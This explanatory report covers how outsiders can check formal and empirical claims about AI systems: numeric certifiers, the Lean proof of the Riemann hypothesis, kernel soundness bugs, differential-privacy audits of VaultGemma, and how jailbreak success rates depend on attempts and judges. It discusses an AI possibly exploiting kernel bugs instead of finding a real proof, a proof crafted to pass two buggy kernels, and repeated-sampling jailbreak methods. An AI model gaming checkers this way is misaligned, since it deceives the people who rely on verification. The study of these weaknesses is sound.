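Murray calculates E using a standard result about sums of n products. If each operation has a relative rounding error of at most u, the products contribute an error of at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values. This bound holds for any order of addition, but the computer-checked proof covers only adding the products one after another. In single precision u is 2^−24, so for the 784 pixels of a digit image the error is less than 0.005% of that sum.

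The limit grows with the size of the numbers, so Murray's certifier certified nothing on the networks with the added millions. It would probably reject Szász and colleagues' networks for the same reason, although Murray did not test them.

The certifier also rejects some images that are in fact safe. For the digit classifier, the share of certified images fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%, and four other models lost 1 to 6 percentage points. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, or to 33.0% when Murray used measurements from an extra run in double precision. Each check took only a few milliseconds. ERAN, another verifier that allows for rounding, did worse on the same photographs. The share both certified and correctly classified fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray counted ERAN's rounding errors leniently.

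With 16-bit numbers, Murray's certifier certified nothing. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at that precision the formula allows an error about 3.5 times the total size of the products. The theory also does not cover specialised accelerators or code that merges several operations into one, both of which are common wherever speed matters.

### What to publish about the environment

A developer who uses a margin like Murray's can publish a short list of conditions: the number format, the rounding rule, how extremely small numbers are treated, and the kinds of operation the proof covers. An outsider can then check whether a machine meets these conditions, without knowing the order in which it adds numbers.

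Without such a margin, the guarantee covers only the environment that the developer verified, and an outsider needs to know much more about it:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number format, including the format of running totals | It determines how much each step rounds |
| Exact model of processor or graphics card | It affects the order of addition, and some chips round differently |
| Versions of the libraries, compiler and driver | They choose the algorithm and the instructions |
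| Settings for fused instructions and extremely small numbers | Machines differ in their defaults |
| Number of threads and of simultaneous requests | Both can change how the program splits a sum |
| The verifier's own assumptions about arithmetic | A proof for exact numbers, or for another order, may not apply |

VNN-LIB 2.0 requires a specification to declare its number type, but this covers only part of the first row. The developer should also take the details from a log of the run rather than from the settings. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra set ONNX Runtime to use a particular set of arithmetic routines, it accepted the setting without an error, but the logs showed that it had used the default routines throughout.

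## Machine-checked proofs: the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and bugs in verified software

Outsiders can check a proof in pure mathematics more completely than a proof about a deployed neural network, because a theorem does not run on hardware, where rounding can make a network behave differently from what was proved. In November 2026, outsiders took about a day to confirm a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude. Researchers also write machine-checked proofs about software. Outsiders who tested several verified programs found bugs, but outside the parts that the proofs covered.

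### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Lean dates from 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). An author usually writes a proof as a series of high-level commands. Lean expands these into a complete proof, and a proof checker called the kernel accepts or rejects every step. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that nobody has to trust the program that expands the commands, because the kernel has to reject a bad proof wherever it came from. The expanded proof is a certificate, like the ones PICID writes for neural networks.

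Every proof also depends on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows a proof to choose an object from any non-empty collection, and the third treats objects as equal once the author has grouped them as equivalent. Most mathematicians use all three without hesitation. But an author can also declare new axioms, including one that assumes the result being proved, or write "sorry" to skip a step. In an axiom audit, Lean lists every axiom that the final theorem depends on and shows whether any step was skipped.

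The list of axioms can depend on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that uses two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, because the newer release proves a routine fact differently. The theorem's meaning is the same in both.

### What the formal statement means

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s). For some values of s it equals the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to nearly all other complex numbers. The places where it equals zero govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains a formal definition of the hypothesis. In ordinary notation it is:

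```
For every complex number s:
    if ζ(s) = 0,
    and s is not −2, −4, −6, ...,
    and s is not 1,
    then the real part of s is 1/2.
```

The zeros at −2, −4 and so on are well understood, and the hypothesis has always excluded them. The condition about 1 is needed because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so Mathlib has to supply a placeholder.

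Placeholder values like this can make a formal statement wrong. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formal conjectures, leaves out a broader version called the Extended Riemann Hypothesis because Mathlib's definition of the relevant function returns 0 wherever its sum doesn't converge. A careless formal statement would count those points as actual zeros.

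The definition of the ordinary hypothesis has been open to inspection for some time. Contributors to mathlib added it "just for fun", according to the record of that change, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) then described it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before Alpöge's announcement. Other people therefore wrote this specification before the announcement, whereas a developer who writes both a safety claim and its specification can adjust one to suit the other.

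### A day of checking

Alpöge announced the proof on his website, alpo.ge, with the Lean code in 14 downloadable parts and no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so ordinary peer review was impossible.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a different procedure eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His four questions ask if the code compiles, if the theorem it proves is the formal statement, if that statement means the same as the one mathematicians write in ordinary language, and if the proof depends on a bug in Lean's kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release.

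People needed to read very little of the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 supply the proof. But a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" may state something else, because an author can redefine a familiar term. The community therefore wrote a new file that contains only the statement and takes all its definitions from Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proved, and both found an exact match.

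In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026) ruled out a doctored library by comparing 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. He also compiled all 175,187 modules (Lean files) and found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

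Compiling Lean code means running it, which is risky when the code comes from a stranger or an AI system. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he isolated the code first, in case it deleted files. The computer then ran out of memory. Buzzard could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so he was relying on the claimant's hardware to check its proof.

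An exported proof reduces both problems. It is plain data that can't execute anything, and once one person has exported it, others can check it without compiling the source. Sutherland published the export with instructions, which makes the Riemann proof unusually well supplied:

| Item | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|
| System | Not needed, since the theorem is about numbers |
| Specification | Mathlib's definition, and a 47-megabyte file with the statements to compare |
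| Evidence | The exported proof, 7.7 gigabytes compressed and 61.6 unpacked, with SHA-256 fingerprints |
| Tool | Lean and Mathlib 4.33.1 for the source; exact versions of the separate checkers |
| Environment | About 50 gigabytes of memory for the fastest checker, or 100 for the full comparison |
| Assumptions | The three standard axioms |
| Means | Public downloads and the commands to type |

The fastest checker, con-leche, accepted the whole export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. A third, lean4lean, accepted all but five modules at its default settings, and accepted those five after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps.

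The results also depended on which version of each checker was used. The copies of con-leche and the related checker con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. The copy of lean4lean in the same release couldn't read files from Lean 4.33. A hurried outsider might have mistakenly reported either outcome as a rejection of the proof.

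In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the work on computers at the University of Waterloo, starting from Alpöge's archive. He searched all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, then compiled them, audited the axioms, ran every module through Lean's kernel again and checked the result with nanoda. All four machine checks finished without errors by 21 November. Rubinstein also published the scripts and a dated log that includes the problems encountered.

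On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein found that its 794 modules compiled and used the same three axioms. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The run probably took that long partly because Lean's own kernels use only one processor thread.

None of this explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. That leaves mathematicians a lot of work, but it doesn't make the result less certain.

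### Why one kernel was not enough

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. In his postmortem, De Moura traced the error to a missing check in how the kernel handled certain data types. Without that check, the kernel could accept an ill-formed definition that led to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

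The usual precautions didn't catch the false proof. An axiom audit would have found nothing wrong, because Lean listed no axioms for it (Openwall, 2026). The proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. Nanoda performed the check that Lean's official kernel lacked, but the week-old copy in use had an unrelated bug, and the proof was constructed to exploit both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs before anyone reported Lean's. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because it copied that part of the kernel's design.

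De Moura still thinks independent kernels work, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but he advises keeping both kernels up to date. An AI system at OpenAI later found more errors in the official kernel, and nanoda caught every one, which supports his view. As with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, a second checker helps most when it doesn't share code with the first.

Con-leche goes further, because it comes with a proof of its own correctness. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler and runtime that Lean programs need to run. Con-ron is a Rust translation of con-leche, with a further proof that it follows the same algorithm, so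 a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime would be unlikely to affect both.

Bugs in Lean's runtime are a real concern. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug outside the kernel, in how Lean cuts up text, that made a nonsensical proof look as if Lean had checked it. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version that Alpöge's proof uses. But nanoda, which doesn't run on Lean's runtime, accepted Alpöge's proof too.

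Claude helped find the Riemann proof, and it also wrote con-leche and the proof of con-leche's correctness, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to run their checks. This dependence on Claude would be uncomfortable if the case rested only on con-leche and those two reports, but it also rests on nanoda, the official kernel, and fingerprints that anyone can compare with a few commands.

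Some people worried that an AI system might look for a kernel bug because that was easier than finding a proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Still, an outsider checking an AI-written proof should assume that the AI might find holes no human author would have looked for.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

However many kernels check a proof, they cannot establish that the formal statement is the intended one. Buzzard illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is therefore a counterexample.

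That mistake would have stopped any proof from compiling, because the statement is false. Other mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target exactly with a subtraction that Lean cuts off at zero. Under that rule 6 − 20 is 0, so the primes 3 and 3, which add up to 6, count as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

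A published Lean proof can also prove less than its paper claims without any trick. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 of its mathematics papers. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered a paper's main result, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" would have assumed it did.

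Reading the formal statement of a theorem isn't always practical. To understand one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a person would need to read more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully.

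Buzzard suggests that the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that the proof went through. This is a good argument for a classification, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably leave the list incomplete and the theorem false. It works poorly for safety claims, because a mistake in a definition can make the property easier to prove, as the digit reader's brightness error did.

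### Proofs about programs

Programs have a second weakness that numbers don't, because they depend on unverified code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps several servers in agreement even when messages get lost or machines crash. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing the systems with faulty network traffic and disk errors.

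| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs |
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the proved part and the outside world | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
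| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Some of these bugs were serious. Verdi's server accepted line breaks inside a client's request, so a client could insert a second command. Later requests then returned the wrong data, so a request for the first key got the value stored under the second. In Chapar, the network could deliver the same update twice, and the server would apply it both times, overwriting newer data. The proof assumed a reliable network, but the server sent its updates by a method that can duplicate or lose them.

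The proofs did work, though. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically searched for errors in the protocols, which are the hardest part to get right. They found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many. The sample was only three research prototypes, and the researchers excluded faults in the operating system and the core of the verifier. The table therefore isn't a guide to how often each kind of bug occurs, but it is good evidence about where to look. The code at the boundary was typically only a few hundred lines, and a testing kit that concentrated on it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

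A more recent test came out the same way. Zlib is a widely used program for compressing data, and lean-zip is a version in Lean with a proof that decompressing always recovers the original. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how a Claude agent attacked it over a weekend. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs, here more than 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs elsewhere:

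- Lean's runtime could write past the end of the memory it had reserved, a kind of error that attackers often exploit. Every version of Lean up to that point had this bug.
- The part of lean-zip that opens archive files could fail when given a malicious one. Nobody had verified that part.

According to the post's conclusion, which jmason.ie (2026) reproduced in April, the proofs covered neither bug. The archive bug came from a missing specification. The other was in a component that every Lean program relies on without proof. A company could truthfully advertise lean-zip's compression as proved correct even though a bad file could still crash the program.

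Sometimes the theorem is about a translation of the program rather than the program itself. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate parts of the standard Python interpreter from C into Lean, function by function. Lean has checked nearly 19,000 theorems and lemmas about the translation. The agents tested each function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, but they didn't prove that the two always match. The work has produced 418 bug reports about Python, so the translation is close enough to be useful. Anyone relying on the theorems would still have to accept the tests as evidence that the translation matches real Python.

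### A line that everyone accepts, or pages that people dispute

Until recently, the main obstacle to proofs about software was the labour. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that the team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Language models can now do much of that work. Langley argues that, in theory, once the statement to be proved is right, it only matters that a proof exists. If so, outsiders can focus on checking that the statement is right.

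Checking the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis took little effort because it is one line built on definitions that experts had already examined, and mathematicians agree on what it should mean. A software specification, however, has to describe the desired behaviour in every situation, as well as whatever the network, files and users might do. Fonseca and colleagues note that people often only read a specification through before trusting it.

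People can also disagree about what a specification should contain. IronFleet's developers verified a shared counter. If the network duplicated a request to add 1, the counter could go up by 2 and still meet the specification. Fonseca and colleagues classed this as a bug, but the developers had not changed the specification when the study appeared. MIT's course notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, warn that a specification may guarantee too little or too much, and leave this example as a question.

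A formal safety specification for a language model would need a definition of a harmful answer, and no such definition is nearly as widely accepted as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. An outsider who received a flawless proof that a model met the specification would first have to argue about whether the definition was right.

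## A privacy guarantee refuted by audit, and one published for a language model

Unlike harmlessness, the privacy of training data has a formal definition that most researchers accept, called differential privacy. It limits how much any single record can affect the result of a calculation such as training a neural network. Developers care about it because models can memorise parts of their training data, which other people can then extract. Developers can prove a privacy guarantee mathematically, but the proof concerns the training procedure, and outsiders often receive only the model it produced. In 2022 auditors refuted one such guarantee because they could run the procedure themselves. Google's VaultGemma, a language model released in 2025 with a similar guarantee, is much harder to check.

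### What ε and δ mean

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in that one of them contains an extra record. A training procedure M uses random numbers, so it can produce many different models from the same data. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

```
Pr[M(D) is in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ
```

If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. At ε = 2, the record can make a result up to e² (about 7.4) times as likely. The allowance δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition.

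The definition has a consequence that people can test. Suppose an attacker looks at a model and guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. The true-positive rate is how often the attacker says "yes" when the record was there, and the false-positive rate is how often the attacker says "yes" when it wasn't. For any attacker,

```
true-positive rate  ≤  e^ε × false-positive rate + δ
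```

Suppose a hospital claims ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001 for a model trained on patient records. An attacker who wrongly says "yes" 1% of the time can correctly say "yes" at most about 1.23% of the time, because e^0.21 is about 1.23. That is hardly better than guessing. If an attacker managed 5% with the same error rate, the claim would be false, because ε would have to be at least ln((0.05 − 0.00001) / 0.01), or about 1.6. A privacy audit measures how well an attack works, then uses the formula to calculate the smallest ε consistent with the result.

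### The 2022 refutation

The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates from each one a gradient, which is a proposed change to the weights. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients, and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. More noise gives a lower ε but usually a less accurate model.

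In *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022) proposed applying the limits inside each layer of the network instead. They reported 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.07. The best earlier version of DP-SGD they knew of had reached 98.1% with ε = 2.93. They published a proof, their settings and their code.

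Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the most accurate version, whose claimed guarantee was ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. To create a record that would be easy to detect, they took a digit image from outside the training set, gave it the wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They then trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 ordinary images and another 100,000 on those images plus the altered one. They guessed that a model had been trained on the altered image if its error on that image was below a threshold. They had chosen the image and the threshold using about 28,000 other models, which they discarded so that the choice couldn't bias the result.

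The attack said "yes" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. With ε = 0.21, 174 false positives would allow only about 216 true positives. To rule out luck, Tramèr and colleagues used very cautious estimates of the two rates, 4,491 and 274 per 100,000:

```
ε  ≥  ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274)  >  2.79
```

If this bound were false, the probability of getting it by chance would have been less than one in ten billion. The true ε was therefore at least 13 times the published one. The work took about 50 hours on eight graphics cards, but 1,000 models, which would take roughly eight hours on one card, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

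The mistake was in the code, not the proof. The program averaged the model's error over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's gradient by 4,096. It then applied the full limit to these smaller gradients, and divided by 4,096 again when calculating how much noise to add. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. With that noise, the formula from the original proof guarantees only that ε is at most about 17,000, which is no protection in practice. The audit and the proof together place the true value between 2.79 and about 17,000.

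Such errors are hard to see in a program's output. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a program that adds half the noise it should, which changes the results only subtly. Experts make these mistakes too. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar cases. Two of the researchers who developed backpropagation clipping later co-wrote NIST's advice on judging privacy claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, which made the models significantly less accurate.

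The auditors needed the code, the settings, a public dataset and some computing power, but not any model that Stevens and colleagues had trained. The code was essential because anyone who reimplemented the method from the paper would probably have added the right amount of noise and missed the bug, although the resulting lower accuracy might have been a clue.

A failed attack would not have confirmed the claim, because the guarantee covers every possible record and every possible attack, and Tramèr and colleagues had tried one kind of attack on a few images.

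### What audits can do now

Training a large language model 100,000 times is infeasible, so newer audits insert many test records, called canaries, into a single training run. The auditor decides at random which canaries to include and later guesses which ones were used in training. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports an audit of this kind that, with white-box access, gave lower bounds between 63% and 84% of the proved ε. The audit also detected faulty implementations that earlier single-run audits had missed.

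Other audits give lower bounds far below the proved value. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), an audit of an image classifier with a proved ε of 8 gave a lower bound of 0.392. If the developer had falsely claimed an ε of 0.5, this audit would not have exposed the claim. The attack may have been weak, but the proof may also be pessimistic. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) points out that standard proofs allow for an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model. An attacker who sees only the final version may learn less. For some algorithms, single-run audits also seem unable to reach the true ε, however many canaries they use (*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, 2025).

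In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) audit language models using canaries, which are unusual but plausible texts written by another language model. They add 3,000 canaries to the training data, keep 3,000 more as a control group, and compare how much training raised the probability of each. They recommend adding canaries to the run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use, but only the developer can do this.

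Auditors can also look inside the program. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, run the program on two datasets that differ by one record, with the same random numbers, and force each noise-adding step to return the same output both times. If anything else differs between the runs, private data has leaked past the noise. They also check that the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by no more than the assumed limit. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. One library removed extreme values from its data but then used the unfiltered version.

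In Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, the violation came from using the exact size of the dataset, which can reveal whether somebody's record is in it. A user had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces a related problem to the published proofs, many of which leave out the step where the program divides the noisy total by the batch size. If the batch size depends on the size of the dataset, one extra record slightly changes the amount of noise, and an attacker can detect the change by examining many weights together. Wang, Cui and colleagues audited four implementations on small datasets, and all four leaked more than the proofs allowed. An audit that compares a program with its proof can therefore also show that the proof analyzes the wrong procedure.

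### What Google published about VaultGemma

The technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes its model, which has about one billion parameters, as the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The report states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

| Item | What Google published | What is missing |
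|---|---|---|
| System | A description of the training procedure, and the weights it produced | The training program |
| Specification | ε, δ, the 1,024-token unit, and how the two datasets in the definition may differ | How often each document appears |
| Evidence | The amount of noise, the batch size, the number of steps, and the result of a memorisation test | Training logs, and the texts used in the test |
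| Tool | Two open-source libraries, one for adding noise and one for calculating ε | Their exact versions, and the code that connects them to Google's training system |
| Environment | 2,048 of Google's TPUv6e chips | Most software versions |
| Assumptions | The program picks sequences at random, in a stated way | A record of which sequences it picked |
| Means | A licence to download and run the weights | The dataset of 13 trillion tokens, and comparable computing power |

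An outsider can recalculate ε from these figures, at least roughly. The calculation requires δ, the noise multiplier (0.6143481), the number of steps (100,000) and the probability that a given sequence is in a given batch. The report doesn't state that probability, but it gives an average batch size of 517,989 sequences. If 13 trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, the probability is about 1 in 24,500. Recalculating ε could expose a mistake in Google's arithmetic, but it wouldn't reveal whether the program added less noise than the report says.

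The noise came from JAX-Privacy. Balle and McKenna (2025) confirm in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* that Google used the library's components for VaultGemma. Cebere, Erb and colleagues found no violation in the library, though they stress that this doesn't prove it correct. Their audit didn't cover Google's own code around the library. That code splits each batch into 64 parts, adds noise to each part and averages the results. A scaling error like the one from 2022 could occur there. Nothing suggests that Google made one, but outsiders can't inspect the code. The problem that Wang and colleagues found doesn't directly apply, because VaultGemma's proof compares datasets of equal size, one of which has a blank in place of the record.

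The guarantee also applies to individual training sequences, which is narrower than protecting personal data in general. In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence but can learn one that appears in many. "Essentially" overstates the protection, since ε = 2 still allows one sequence to make an answer 7.4 times as likely. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. The usual rule for groups of records multiplies ε by the number of copies, so the bound for a text with seven copies would be 14, or a factor of about 1.2 million. Most sources contributed each document fewer than three times.

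### What the weights can reveal

Examining the VaultGemma weights that Google released cannot establish that ε is at most 2, because ε depends on all the results the training procedure could have produced, and the released weights are only one of them. For example, a program that ignores its data and always outputs these weights has an ε of 0. A program that outputs the same weights if one particular sequence is in the data, and different weights if it is not, has no finite ε, because anyone who sees the weights knows that the sequence was there.

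Google tested VaultGemma by taking about a million random passages from the training data, giving the model 50 tokens of each and checking whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison, all trained without differential privacy, sometimes did. The model's download page, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, presents this as strong validation of the training method. The result is good evidence that the model rarely recites its training data, because finding no matches in a million passages means the true rate is probably below about 3 in a million. But it is weak evidence about ε, because an attacker can sometimes detect that a passage was in the training data even when the model can't recite it. Outsiders can still attack the model themselves, but they can't repeat Google's test on the same passages, which Google has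 not released.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditors who have only the finished model. The auditor collects some texts that were certainly in the training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and some that certainly weren't, such as pages written after training. The two groups may also differ in other ways. If the first contains books from before 2020 and the second books from after 2023, an attacker can tell them apart by vocabulary, even if the model leaks nothing. The method estimates how easily someone could separate the groups without the model and corrects for that. In tests, it produced usable lower bounds for GPT-2, a small language model, trained on Wikipedia text.

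An outsider who tried this on VaultGemma also wouldn't know where each sequence began or how many copies of a text the model saw, because Google's program joined short documents together and cut up long ones. If an attack on a Wikipedia page implied an ε of 5, Google could reply that the page had been in the data three times, and the guarantee allows an ε of 6 for three copies.

Researchers have used the weights for other purposes. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how factually accurate VaultGemma's writing is. On AI topics, it scored 43.2% on average, compared with 51.9% for a similar Gemma model trained without differential privacy. These results can help people decide whether to use the model, but they don't test its privacy guarantee.

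Google could make a future model easier to audit by adding canaries during training and later publishing them with the control group. Outsiders could then calculate a lower bound on ε from the weights alone, without seeing any private data. They would have to trust that Google chose the canaries at random and trained on them as described. Cryptographic proofs might reduce the need for that trust, though Cebere, Erb and colleagues note that such proofs can show only that a developer followed the stated procedure, not that the procedure has the claimed ε.

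## Re-running a refusal rate: prompts, judges and model versions

Google's privacy claim for VaultGemma rests on a formula, but the most common safety claims about language models rest on counts of test results, for example that a model refused 94% of harmful requests or that attacks on it succeeded 3% of the time. These percentages depend on how the test is run as well as on the model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind of attack, tried on three models, succeeded 96.0% of the time under one method of labelling the answers and 2.7% of the time under another.

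### What fixes the number

In a refusal test, testers send harmful requests to a model, and a judge labels each answer. The judge is usually a program, because expert labelling is expensive. Testers may also use jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request so that the model answers something it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which this works. To get the same number again, an outsider needs to know all of the following:

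| Choice | What an outsider needs | How it can change the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | Every request, word for word | Some requests may be harder to refuse, or not really harmful |
| Attempts | The number of answers per request, and the rule for combining them | More attempts give the model more chances to fail |
| Judge | The program, its instructions and its threshold | Judges disagree about what counts as harmful |
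| System prompt | The operator's instructions, which the model reads before the request | They can make the model more cautious |
| Sampling settings | The temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word) and the length limit | Randomness brings out rare answers |
| Filters | The programs that screened requests and answers | They can block what the model would have said |
| Checkpoint | The exact version of the weights | Another version may behave differently |

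Published papers often leave out details needed to re-run a refusal rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many definitions of the attack success rate were ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omitted the calculation. Vishwarupe and colleagues list the typical gaps in a claim like "refuses 94%" as a withheld prompt set, missing instructions for the people rating the answers, and no reason for the chosen threshold.

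### Counting the best of many attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the same Llama 2 model, in which one method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. The original researchers had generated one answer per request for the lower-scoring method and 392 for the higher-scoring one, eight from each of 49 combinations of settings. A scoring program then picked the most promising of the 392, and the request counted as a success if the judge also rated that answer a success.

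Suppose that each answer to a request has only a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 ≈ 0.98
```

A method that almost never works on a single attempt could therefore score 98%. The 0.89 and the 0.31 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

Sending requests repeatedly can raise the share that get a harmful answer, even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one unaltered to a small Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge flagged at least one answer as harmful. The original study had reported 31% for a single attempt and 88% for its best jailbreak. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but most of the jailbreak's apparent effect could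 have come from the number of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger effect at an ordinary temperature. When they sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model once each, all three of their judges agreed that none had succeeded. When they collected 100 answers to each request, a judge that looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, and a judge based on a language model counted 25. A developer could therefore truthfully publish a refusal rate of 100% for this model while an outsider truthfully reported that it had answered half of the same requests. Because people who want a harmful answer will probably ask again if the model refuses, Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers also report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

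Some of the 160 requests in the earlier experiment were not harmful. One asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The 31% and the 83% are therefore poor measures of how dangerous the model is. An outsider can find this problem only by reading the prompts.

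### Judges that disagree

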